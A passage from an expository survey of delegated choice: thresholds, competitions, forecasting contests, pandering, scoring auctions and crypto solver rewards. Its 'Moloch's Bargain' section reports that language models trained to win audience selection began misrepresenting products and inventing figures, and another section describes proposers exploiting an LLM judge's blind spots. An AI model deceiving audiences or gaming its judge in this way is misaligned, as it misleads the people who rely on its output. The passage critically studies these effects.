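They also judge outcomes by different equilibria. Most of the bounds that Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove hold in every equilibrium, and their example in which everyone submits their worst candidate concerns the worst equilibrium. Bechtel and Dughmi define the principal's share by her best equilibrium. By that measure, competition succeeds in the same example, because everyone submitting their best candidate is also an equilibrium. Bechtel and Dughmi need much steeper payoffs in their own construction because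 they have to rule out every good equilibrium.

Their conclusion is therefore right about what a well-informed principal can be sure of when proposers can't see one another's candidates, but it doesn't show that competition is useless to her in ordinary cases. With independent payoffs and no threshold, the five proposers in the table would give her about 0.96 under incomplete information if each expected the others to submit their best. That is more than a threshold gets her from proposers who don't compete.

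### A rule that uses both

The principal can combine a threshold with competition. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that, under complete information, the winner must then meet the threshold and match the runner-up's best candidate. With two proposers who have two candidates each, adding the threshold of 0.41 raises the principal's result from 0.733 to 0.746.

Bechtel and Dughmi's private-reporting rule can also impose a threshold under incomplete information. They call it a Myerson-type mechanism, after the economist Roger Myerson, whose revenue-maximising auction converts each bid into an adjusted number, called a virtual value, before comparing bids. The delegation version compares virtual values instead of x, calculating them with a formula the principal has announced. The strongest proposer still gets its favourite among its candidates that beat everything its rivals reported. The principal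 rejects everything if every virtual value is negative, so she can impose a threshold by giving a negative virtual value to any answer below it.

Suppose the strongest proposer has three candidates, worth 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 to the principal, and prefers them in the reverse order. The best rival candidate is worth 0.55. With no threshold, the proposer wins with its favourite, and the principal receives 0.60. With a threshold of 0.70, the proposer wins with the candidate worth 0.85.

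Honest reporting is still the best strategy when the principal uses virtual values. If a proposer overstates a candidate's value and the principal adopts that candidate, she discovers the lie and nobody gets anything. The principal uses a proposer's report of its own payoffs only after that proposer has won, to pick its favourite candidate, so the proposer has no reason to misstate its payoffs either.

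Ties are a small exception. Under Bechtel and Dughmi's rule, the winner's answer must be strictly better than every rival's, but a fixed order decides when the top virtual values are equal. A proposer who comes first in that order may gain by hiding its best candidate and winning the tie with one it prefers. The principal can remove this incentive by letting that proposer win with a tying candidate even when it reports a better one.

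Bechtel and Dughmi use the theorem that one submission per proposer is enough, but their setting has incomplete information, which the theorem's proof does not cover. The example with five proposers and five candidates each suggests that the theorem fails under incomplete information. If payoffs are so steep that everyone would submit the worst acceptable candidate, the best common threshold gives the principal 0.936. The private-reporting rule gives her 0.954 without a threshold, because proposers who report all their candidates cannot hide the ones their rivals have to beat.

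## When the selector misjudges proposals or cannot read them all

Every rule so far, from simple thresholds to the private-reporting rule, requires the principal to be able to tell what a submission is worth. If she has only an imperfect score, such as a reviewer's grade or a test result, even proposers who care only about winning may hold back the candidates that are best for her, as in the earlier example of grant reviewers who reward polished writing.

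### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests show that this can happen even when the score is fair on average. Each forecaster states the probability of an event, and the organiser wants to know what they believe. She scores each forecaster by squared error, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% minimises their expected squared error by saying 70%. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Paying every forecaster according to their score rewards honesty, but giving one prize for the best score does not.

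Suppose five forecasters all believe 70%, and four of them report 70%. The table shows what the fifth can expect if ties are broken at random. The last column is for a lottery explained below.

| Fifth forecaster's report | Expected squared error | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.220 | 30% | 19.8% |
| 70% | 0.210 | 20% | 20.0% |
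| 71% | 0.210 | 70% | 20.0% |
| 100% | 0.300 | 70% | 18.2% |

If rivals honestly report 70%, a forecaster who reports anything higher wins whenever the event occurs. A report of 71% is enough, and it is almost as accurate. But rivals who expect a report of 71% can report 72%, so a forecaster who is unsure how high the others will go has a reason to report more than 71%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. An organiser who takes the reports at face value will think that well-calibrated forecasters are overconfident. One who knows how they exaggerate can correct for it, but only if different beliefs produce different reports. If everyone who believes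 60% or more reports 100%, the organiser can't distinguish a belief of 60% from one of 95%.

In the simplest contest, the informed forecaster exaggerates all the way to certainty. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) works out the equilibrium for one event and two forecasters, one who knows the true probability and one who knows nothing and believes 50%. If the true probability is 10%, the informed forecaster says 0%, and the other picks 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster then wins 70% of the time, but would win only half the time against the same rival by honestly saying 10%.

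Real contestants also think this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He had modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then looked for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This distorts the forecasts and diverts effort from predicting the games to predicting the competitors.

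Exaggeration can help an organiser who averages forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. This result does not apply to a principal who adopts a single answer, because that principal does no averaging.

Monroe and colleagues show that a forecaster who is far ahead can do better by reporting dishonestly, even in a contest with many events, where luck might seem to matter less. In their example, the leader knows the true probability of each event while the others believe 50% for all of them. The leader does better by *hedging*, or moving their reports towards the others', which raises their expected error but makes an upset less likely.

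Suppose each event has an outcome with a 90% probability, the leader knows which outcome it is, and the rivals report 50%. If the leader honestly reports 90%, they lose when more than 30% of the events go the unlikely way. If they report 70%, they lose only when more than 40% do. With 11 events, hedging reduces their chance of losing from 1.9% to 0.3%. With 32 events, the chance falls from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. Hedging also raises the expected squared error per event from 0.09 to 0.13 in both cases.

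These losing probabilities, which are not in the paper, suggest that the problem is less serious than the theorem implies. The theorem shows that honesty is not the leader's best strategy, however many events there are, but the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of events grows, so a leader who cared even slightly about accuracy would stay honest.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be approximately honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about what the other will report. These conditions are more likely to hold when the number of events is moderate, because the better forecaster pulls ahead over many events.

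### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has only a few possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some reports must do equally well. They therefore use a lottery. With n forecasters and a score R between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the squared error, forecaster i wins with probability

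1/n + (1/n) · (Rᵢ − average score of the others)

The forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so the way to maximise this probability is to maximise one's own expected score, which requires reporting honestly. In the table, exaggerating to 100% lowers the chance of winning from 20% to 18.2%. Dividing each score by the total of all scores would also produce probabilities, but it would not keep forecasters honest, because the total depends on the outcome.

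The disadvantage is that the best forecaster often loses. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among ten wins at most 20% of the time. This is partly unavoidable, because Witkowski and colleagues prove that for two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no other rule that keeps forecasters honest picks the more accurate one more often.

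With many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as events are added, but slowly. Suppose each event has a true probability of 90%, and one forecaster believes 90% while another believes 70%. The better forecaster wins each lottery only 52% of the time, so they need about 1,700 events to have a 95% chance of winning the prize. If both forecasters would report honestly even without the lotteries, giving the prize to the one with the best total score would achieve the same with about 30 events.

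An organiser who awards a forecasting prize by lottery can still use every forecast, because the prize doesn't determine which forecasts are used. In delegated choice, the principal adopts the winner's answer, so whenever the lottery picks a weaker proposer, she gets a weaker answer. To avoid that, she would have to pay proposers on some basis other than whether she adopts their answers.

### Recommending what looks good

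The principal can also misjudge proposals when she can see what type of answer she is getting but not how good it is. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who knows the value of several projects and recommends one. The adviser gets the same value from a project as the principal does, so y equals x in the terms used here. They disagree only about the principal's outside option (what she would do if she rejected all the projects), which is worth something to her and nothing to the adviser.

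An invented example shows how this small disagreement distorts the advice. Project A is worth 9 or 2 with equal probability, and project B is worth 8 or 4 with equal probability, independently of A. The principal's outside option is worth 7 to her.

| Value of A | Value of B | Better project | What the adviser recommends in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | A | A |
| 9 | 8 | A | A |
| 2 | 8 | B | B |
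| 2 | 4 | B | A two-thirds of the time, otherwise B |

If the adviser always recommended the better project, a recommendation of A would be worth 9 and a recommendation of B would be worth 6 on average. The principal would accept A and reject B, so an adviser with a poor A would recommend it anyway, preferring an accepted project worth 2 to a rejected one.

In equilibrium, the principal always accepts A and accepts B half the time. In Che and colleagues' description, the adviser multiplies each project's value by its chance of acceptance and compares the results, just as a proposer does under incomplete information. When A is worth 2 and B is worth 4, the results are equal, and the adviser recommends A two-thirds of the time. This makes a recommendation of B better evidence of a good project, raising the average value of B when recommended to exactly 7, so the principal is willing to accept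 it half the time.

Che and colleagues call A the "conditionally better-looking" project. A is worth less than B on average (5.5 compared with 6), but when A is the better of the two, its average value is higher than B's is when B is better. Pandering means favouring such a project even when another would be better for both the adviser and the principal.

The principal gets 7.17 on average, hardly more than her outside option. If she could commit to accepting B slightly more than half the time, the adviser would be honest and she would get almost 7.75. If she weren't bound by this promise, she would break it, because an honest recommendation of B is worth only 6. But commitment doesn't always remove pandering. Che and colleagues find that pandering also occurs under an optimal mechanism without payments.

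The principal can also do better by knowing less. If she couldn't tell A from B, she would accept whichever project the adviser recommended, the adviser would have no reason to pander, and she would get 7.5. In the 2010 working-paper version, Che and colleagues consider two responses to pandering: keeping the principal uninformed in this way and letting the adviser decide. They also find that a project becomes more acceptable when the alternatives are stronger, since beating them is better evidence of its value.

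A grant agency could have this problem if its reviewers trust proposals in an established field more than those in a new one. An investigator with a better idea in the new field might still propose a project in the established field, even if they care about the research exactly as much as the agency does.

### How judging errors grow with the number of candidates

When several proposers care only about winning and know how the principal will score each answer, each submits its highest-scoring candidate. The principal therefore gets the highest-scoring candidate that anyone holds, just as if she had scored them all herself. How good that candidate is depends on what kind of errors she makes in scoring.

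Random errors of moderate size do limited harm. If scores and values follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, the winner's advantage over an average candidate is, on average, 80% of the best candidate's advantage. Adding candidates still helps.

Blind spots are more dangerous. Suppose the principal judges 95% of candidates correctly, but the other 5% have a feature that makes her rank them above everything else, though they are actually no better or worse than average. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, she gets the following.

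| Candidates in total | Chance that the winner exploits the blind spot | Principal's result | Result with perfect judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.758 | 0.833 |
| 25 | 72% | 0.628 | 0.962 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.503 | 0.990 |

A few candidates help the selector, but with 100 she does no better than by picking one at random. Adding proposers or letting each one search for longer makes the problem worse. A threshold doesn't help either, because the candidates she misjudges pass it easily. This matters when a language model does the judging, as in the ALIGN system of Zhu and colleagues, because proposers can generate candidates with little effort and may learn what the judge tends to pick.

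Leaderboards, which publicly rank systems by their score on a test, carry the same risk. A developer who scores 100 versions of a model on the test and enters only the best one is a proposer with 100 candidates. Some versions score well because they are better and others because they happen to suit the test, and choosing the highest score favours both kinds. Keeping the test questions secret is not enough if developers can see the scores of many versions before they choose. A principal can limit this by restricting how many versions a developer may score, or by ranking entries on a new test after developers have chosen them.

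### Language models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to language models when training rewards them for being selected. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. In the elections task, it wrote a short campaign speech from the biography of a real congressional candidate. In the social-media task, it wrote a post about a news article. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

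OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each person read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model wrote two messages about the same item and learned to imitate the one most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. These could show which parts of a message had worked.

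El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version. A gain of 5 points in the table means that the trained version won 55% of the time. The other columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, flagged a message before and after training. It checked the sales messages for misrepresentation, and the speeches and posts for numbers that were not in the source, which El and Zou call disinformation. It also checked the speeches for populist language and the posts for encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

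| Task | Model | Training | Gain in win rate (points) | Misrepresentation (sales) or added numbers | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | |
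| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
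| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Every trained model won more often than its original version, although Qwen gained almost nothing in sales. The flagged behaviour also became more common on every measure except Llama's added numbers in social-media posts. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

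The abstract overstates how closely winning and misbehaving were linked. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The model with that sales gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social-media figures come from a single model and method.

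Percentage increases are also misleading when the behaviour is rare. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training. If we treat each set of messages as a separate random sample, the only increases larger than two standard errors are in the numbers Qwen added to social-media posts, under both training methods. This test is rough because the trained and original models wrote about the same items, and it ignores how consistently some measures rose.

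El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism rose again for both models and both training methods. But on average, disinformation in the elections task did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%, even though the trained models still won more often. The evidence for misrepresentation and populism is therefore stronger than the small individual differences suggest, while the other effects depend on the audience.

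Most of the gain in sales must have come from something other than misrepresentation. With text feedback, Llama's share of flagged pitches rose by about 0.3 points and its win rate by 5.9. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a loss into a win, misrepresentation would account for only about 0.3 points of the gain. By the same reasoning, added numbers account for at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain for Qwen's social-media posts. The models probably learned mainly to write in a style the audience liked, and some became less accurate in the process.

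The measures are crude. The disinformation check flags any message with a quantitative claim missing from the source, so it would flag a harmless number and miss a false statement that contains no number. The sales check flags pitches that recommend, justify or minimise unfair or deceptive conduct, but doesn't test whether the pitch itself is accurate. El and Zou compared each check with human judgements on 20 examples and found good agreement, except for unsafe encouragement. But when only about 1% of pitches are flagged, a false-alarm rate of 1% could account for all the flags, and 20 examples are too few to rule that out.

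Members of the simulated audience saw only the two messages, so they had no way to catch invented details, which directly affects the result. El and Zou point out that real people can use outside knowledge to spot and penalise fabrications. Some of the biographies were of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The audience may also have preferred writing that resembled GPT-4o-mini's own.

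An experiment with real people partly addresses this concern. El and Zou showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to participants, 38 of whom passed the attention checks. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, which overstates certainty because the same people judged the same few pairs. The participants also couldn't check the pitches against the products, so the experiment shows that the style appeals to people but doesn't show that they would accept false claims they could detect.

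In the delegation model, the audience corresponds to the principal, and an attractive but inaccurate message corresponds to a candidate with a high score and a low x. The training changed which messages the models produce, which goes further than choosing among a fixed set of candidates. A principal who trains proposers on her own selections may therefore get worse candidates as well as worse submissions.

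### Reading only some of the proposals

A principal who judges perfectly can still miss the best submission if she doesn't have time to read them all. Hajiaghayi and colleagues let her read only B of the n submissions, where B is at least 2 but smaller than n. Each proposer submits one candidate, and she reads B of them at random and adopts the best of those. Before reading a submission, she knows only who sent it.

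Proposers are ranked here by how good their best candidate is for the principal. Under complete information, a principal who reads every proposal gets a candidate at least as good as the second-ranked proposer's best. If she can read only B of the n proposals, her guarantee falls to the best candidate of the proposer ranked n − B + 2 (Corollary 7.6). With ten proposers and a budget of five, that is the seventh-ranked proposer.

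When proposers do not choose at random, this number follows from a short argument. The B − 1 worst submissions can never win, because any draw of B submissions includes a better one. At least B − 1 proposers therefore earn nothing, and the strongest of them ranks n − B + 2 or better. That proposer's best candidate could not win any draw either, or the proposer would have switched to it. So at most B − 2 of the other submissions are worse than that candidate. Counting the proposer's own submission, at most B − 1 are worse, so every draw of B includes one at least as good.

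With a budget of one, whichever submission she drew would win, so every proposer would submit its own favourite.

The principal can improve this guarantee by drawing the B proposers before anyone submits and announcing who they are. Those B then compete among themselves, she reads all their submissions, and she gets at least the runner-up's best candidate. Even if she draws the B weakest proposers, their runner-up ranks n − B + 2 overall. So the early draw guarantees her at least as much, and usually more. This comparison is not in the paper. The next table applies it to ten proposers with five candidates each and x uniform between 0 and 1.

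| Submissions she reads (B) | Guarantee if she draws after submission | Guarantee if she draws in advance | Result if everyone submits their best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 0.687 | 0.852 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.806 | 0.916 | 0.962 |
| 8 | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.976 |

The first two columns of results are lower limits, so a late draw may do better in practice than those figures. An early draw also spares the other proposers from preparing a submission.

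A threshold also reduces the amount of reading, provided that proposers without an acceptable candidate submit nothing, as Hajiaghayi and colleagues assume. If only six of the ten proposers can meet the threshold and the principal can read five proposals, she is guaranteed a candidate at least as good as the third-ranked proposer's best, rather than the seventh-ranked proposer's. If five or fewer can meet it, she can read every proposal.

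Hajiaghayi and colleagues acknowledge that drawing at random is a naive way to choose what to read. A principal who knew which proposers tend to have good candidates could read their submissions first. The researchers leave this approach as an open problem, along with finding simpler bounds on how much the principal loses for a given budget.

### When checking an answer costs money

The principal may also have to pay to read proposals, rather than face a limit on how many she can read. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* studies a principal with one proposer who knows the value of every alternative and can lie about it. She can pay to inspect an alternative and learn its x, adopt one without inspecting it, or ignore the proposer and search for herself.

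Suppose there are 100 alternatives, each worth 100 with probability 1% and otherwise worth nothing. At least one is valuable about 63% of the time, so the first-best is about 63.

| Cost of one inspection | She searches alone | She inspects only what the proposer submits | She adopts one without inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 62.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When inspection costs little, the proposer saves the principal dozens of wasted inspections. When it costs as much as a good answer is worth, she does best to pick an alternative blindly, which yields only 1 of a possible 63. No mechanism can therefore guarantee a fixed share of the first-best, so the paper compares mechanisms with the best she could achieve given the inspection costs. Finding that best mechanism is computationally intractable in general.

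A simple rule still guarantees a third of it if consulting the proposer is free. The principal calculates in advance her average payoff from two options and takes the better one. She can adopt the alternative with the highest average value without inspecting anything, or she can let the proposer submit one alternative, inspect it, and accept it if it meets a threshold.

The proof shows that no mechanism can achieve more than V + W. V is the highest average value of any alternative, and W is the average value of the best alternative after subtracting its inspection cost, counted as zero whenever the cost exceeds the value. The first option achieves V and the second achieves at least W/2, so the better of the two achieves at least a third of V + W. If every inspection costs the same, the guarantee improves to half.

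If consulting the proposer carries its own fee, the guarantee weakens. A fee of a quarter of W, for example, lowers it from a third to a quarter. For moderately high fees, it is not known whether any constant share can be guaranteed.

With several proposers, the principal could make them compete on their claims, using a rule that is in neither paper. Each proposer submits one candidate and states its x. The principal inspects the submission with the highest claimed x and adopts it if the claim is true. If the claim is false, she discards the submission and inspects the one with the next-highest claim. A proposer gains nothing by exaggerating, because the principal would catch the lie before adopting the submission, and understating x only makes the submission less likely to win. If all the claims are true, the principal gets the best submission after one inspection.

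Proposers who expect to lose have no reason to be honest under this rule, since they earn nothing either way. If many of them exaggerate, the principal has to pay for many inspections, so she may need to bar anyone she catches exaggerating from later competitions. The rule also requires her to recognise a false claim when she inspects it. If an answer has a flaw she cannot detect, she will accept the false claim and adopt the answer.

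## Changing what winners and losers are paid

So far the principal has had to take each proposer's payoffs as given. If she can pay money, she can change what a proposer gains by winning with one answer instead of another, and she can also pay the losers.

Suppose a city (the principal) wants software to schedule its buses, and a contractor (a proposer) has two designs to choose from. The numbers are invented, and amounts are in thousands of dollars.

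| Design | Value to the city (x) | Contractor's own payoff (y) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Reusable | 70 | 40 | 110 |

The reusable design pays the contractor more because other cities would buy it too. Each rival's submission is worth a random amount to the city, uniform between 0 and 100. With one rival and no payment, the custom design wins 90% of the time and gives the contractor an expected payoff of 9. The contractor submits the reusable design instead, because it wins 70% of the time and has an expected payoff of 28.

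### A fixed prize

The simplest payment is the same prize whichever answer wins. If the prize is all the winner gets, the contractor cares only about winning and submits the custom design. The city could arrange this by taking ownership of the winning design and banning its resale, if it can enforce the ban.

If the contractor keeps its own payoffs, adding a prize of F reduces their influence on its choice but doesn't remove it. The contractor then expects 0.9 × (10 + F) from the custom design and 0.7 × (40 + F) from the reusable one. It prefers the custom design only if the prize exceeds 95, which is more than either design is worth to the city.

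The city could instead give the winner a share of x. The table shows roughly how large each payment has to be and how much the city gains, before payments, when the contractor switches to the custom design.

| Rivals | Fixed prize needed | Share of x needed | City's average gain from the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 59% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 30% | 12.9 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 15% | 10.4 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 7% | 8.4 |
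| 5 | 1.9 | 2% | 6.9 |
| 6 | none | none | 5.7 |

Either payment is worth its cost only when there are four or five rivals. With fewer, the city would pay more than it gains, and with six, competition alone is enough. A contractor certain to win would ignore a fixed prize of any size, because it would collect the prize with either design.

The city only needs to rank the submissions to award a fixed prize, as with the rank-based reward in Zhu and colleagues' ALIGN. It has to measure x in money to pay a share. In both cases it must commit to paying after it has seen the designs. Neither payment helps if the city misjudges x, as the forecasting contests showed.

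### When better answers cost effort

A prize also affects which answers proposers look for. Suppose the city bans resale, so the contractor's only reward is a prize of 50. The contractor already has the reusable design. Developing the custom one would cost 8, which it could not recover if it lost.

With one rival, the custom design raises the contractor's chance of winning from 70% to 90%, an increase worth 10. With five rivals, the chance rises from 17% to 59%, an increase worth 21. With 20 rivals, it rises from almost nothing to 12%, which is worth only 6, so the contractor submits the design it already has. In this example, the effort stops being worthwhile at 18 rivals. Adding proposers can discourage each of them from searching.

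Rivals also adjust their effort. In a standard model, n identical contestants compete for a prize of V. Each dollar of effort adds one unit of quality, everyone bears their own costs, and the best entry wins. A rival could beat any fixed level of effort by spending slightly more, so the contestants randomise how much they spend.

Let H(e) be the probability that one contestant spends less than e. Every level of effort they use must earn the same, which in this model is zero, so

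V · H(e)^(n−1) = e

The highest effort therefore averages V · n/(2n − 1). This is 67% of the prize with two contestants and 56% with five, and it approaches 50% as more join. Total effort averages V for any number of contestants, but the principal adopts only one entry.

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an organiser with a fixed budget who decides how many contestants to shortlist. To get the highest expected effort from any one contestant, the organiser should admit two and give the whole budget to the winner. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022) cites a 2001 result by Moldovanu and Sela that a single prize is also best for total effort if everyone takes part.

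The advice to admit only two contestants applies when effort alone determines quality. If luck also matters, each additional contestant is another chance of finding something good, which was the main benefit of additional proposers in earlier sections. A principal therefore has more reason to invite many proposers when searching takes little effort and its results are unpredictable.

Paying some of the losers can also make sense. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) reviews work on total effort and finds that a single prize is best in most models, even when quality is effort plus chance. In one exception, from Glazer and Hassin (1988), each extra dollar matters less to contestants than the last, and the best contest gives equal prizes to everyone except the person who made the least effort.

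The cost of taking part can also justify several prizes. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) studies contestants who decide whether to enter but not how hard to work. A single prize is best only if the total prize money divided by the cost of entering is at most

(1 + 1/(n−1))^(n−1)

This limit is 2 for two potential contestants and 2.44 for five, and it never exceeds e (about 2.72). If entering the bus-software contest cost 8, a budget of 50 would be 6.25 times the cost, so under these assumptions the city should split the budget.

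### Scoring auctions

If the city knew the contractor's payoffs, it could make the contractor indifferent between the two designs by paying 30 more for the custom one. But the custom design is worth only 20 more to the city, so the extra payment would not be worthwhile. A scoring auction takes both differences into account without requiring the city to know y.

In a scoring auction, each proposer submits an answer and a price, and the buyer ranks the offers by a formula announced in advance. The simplest formula is x minus the price, which is what the buyer would be left with. Che (1993) analysed such auctions for government procurement in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*.

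In the second-score version, the winner's price rises until its score is only as high as the runner-up's. If the runner-up's score is s, the winner receives x − s. The contractor's total profit from winning is therefore

y + (x − s) = (x + y) − s

The contractor cannot affect s, so its better design is the one with the larger sum, x + y. It also wants to win exactly when that sum exceeds s, and it can ensure this by naming a price of −y, which makes its score x + y. This strategy is best whatever its rivals do.

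Suppose the runner-up's score is 80. With the reusable design, the contractor offers to pay the city 40, for a score of 110. It ends up paying only 10 and makes a profit of 30. With the custom design, it would receive 10 and make a profit of 20. The contractor therefore submits the reusable design, even though the city values the custom one more.

The city ends up with 80 either way, because the payment makes up for the weaker design. In a first-score auction, the winner receives the price it named, so its profit is x + y minus its own score. For any given score, the reusable design is still more profitable, but the contractor now has to guess how low a score will win.

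The result changes if proposers cannot pay the principal, as in most grant competitions. The reusable design could then score at most 70 and would lose to the rival's 80, so the contractor would submit the custom design, receive 10 and make a profit of 20. If the contractor knew only that rival scores were uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, it would still choose the reusable design against one rival, because its expected profit would be 52.5, compared with 49.5 for the custom design. Against two rivals, it would choose the custom design, with an expected profit of 32.4, compared with 31.0 for the reusable one.

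Che found that the buyer's best formula gives quality less weight than the buyer actually places on it. In his setting, suppliers who can provide quality cheaply have an advantage that grows with the weight on quality. A lower weight brings the runner-up closer to the winner and so reduces the winner's profit.

In the bus example, suppose the rival's design is worth 80 to the city and nothing to the rival. The contractor's advantage then comes from its own payoff, so the adjustment goes the other way, and the city gains by giving x more weight. If the score is 1.4x minus the price, the contractor still wins with the reusable design but has to pay the city 14, and the city ends up with 84. The contractor switches to the custom design once the weight exceeds 1.5. At 1.6, the city has to pay 16 for that design and ends up with only 74.

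The buyer therefore has to put a monetary value on x and commit to the formula. In the second-score version, it must also report the runner-up's score honestly, even though overstating it would save the buyer money.

### Paying for results instead of claims

Sometimes nobody can measure x until the principal has used the answer. Csóka's solution, in *Efficient Teamwork*, is to make the proposer responsible for the result. For example, an agent asks for $20 to do a job and claims a 50% chance of finishing early, which would be worth $10 more to the principal. A cautious principal ignores the claim and treats this as an offer to finish late. If the agent instead asks for $25 if it finishes early and $15 if it finishes late, the principal is equally well off either way and does not have to believe the claim.

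The city could also pay the contractor whatever the software turns out to be worth, minus the runner-up's bid. The contractor's expected profit is again x + y minus a number it cannot affect, so it chooses the reusable design. This payment also gives the contractor a reason to work hard after winning, even if the city cannot observe its effort.

The disadvantage is that the contractor bears the risk. If the custom design had a 90% chance of being worth 100 and would otherwise be worth nothing, a contractor that owed the city 80 would make 30 if the design worked and lose 70 if it failed. A small firm might not be able to afford that loss, or might go bankrupt without paying.

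### A market that pays for the margin

CoW Protocol, an exchange for crypto tokens, pays proposers roughly this way. A trader says which tokens they want to swap and the worst price they will accept. Firms called solvers then compete by proposing ways to carry out the trade. CoW DAO, the organisation that governs the exchange, scores a proposal by the traders' surplus (what they get beyond their minimum) plus the fees it earns for the exchange.

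The exchange first attached a preset reward to each order, with larger rewards for riskier orders, according to CoW Protocol's *An auction model for solver rewards*. Solvers responded by promising more than their routes returned. In an example from *"Pennying" as a strategy to win more auctions*, a solver promises $1,515 from a route that returns $1,510. It covers the missing $5 itself and collects a reward worth about $10. A solver with a slightly better route could lose to one willing to give up more of its reward.

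A later proposal, published on Goverland, replaced this with a second-price rule, which paid the winner the observed quality of its solution minus the second-highest score. Several solvers can now win the same auction. According to CoW DAO's *Solver rewards*, the exchange calculates a solver's reward by taking the total score of the winning solutions and subtracting what the total would have been without that solver's bids. It also subtracts the score of any winning solution that the solver fails to carry out in time.

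*How penalties affect bidding of solvers* explains the incentive in the case of one order. Suppose a solver finds a route with a surplus of S, promises the trader s and keeps the rest. If the runner-up's score is r, the solver earns

(S − s) + (s − r) = S − r

The promise cancels out, so the solver does best by picking the route with the largest total surplus. The amount it keeps corresponds to y, and the amount it promises corresponds to x. Solvers can move money freely between the two, so the conflict between the custom and reusable designs doesn't arise.

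Trades sometimes fail, and the solver then owes r. If a trade succeeds with probability p, the solver's expected profit is pS − r, so it should promise pS. For example, the solver should promise $9 for a route with a surplus of $10 and a 90% chance of success.

In practice, the exchange caps both rewards and penalties. On Ethereum, the reward cannot exceed half the protocol fee from the solver's trades. When this cap applies, the solver earns less by promising more, as in a first-price auction, and has to guess what its rivals will offer. The cap on penalties encourages solvers to overpromise. With a $20 cap, a solver whose route has a surplus of $100 and a 90% chance of success should promise about $98 instead of $90. The post adds that solvers seem to overbid regularly and cover the losses with their rewards.

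The exchange can run this system because it observes each trade on a public ledger soon after choosing the winner. CoW DAO's *Solver competition rules* still prohibit inflating scores with fake tokens or sham trades. CoW DAO monitors settlements for these tricks and can confiscate funds from solvers that use them repeatedly. A principal buying research or advice would find it much harder to check what it received.

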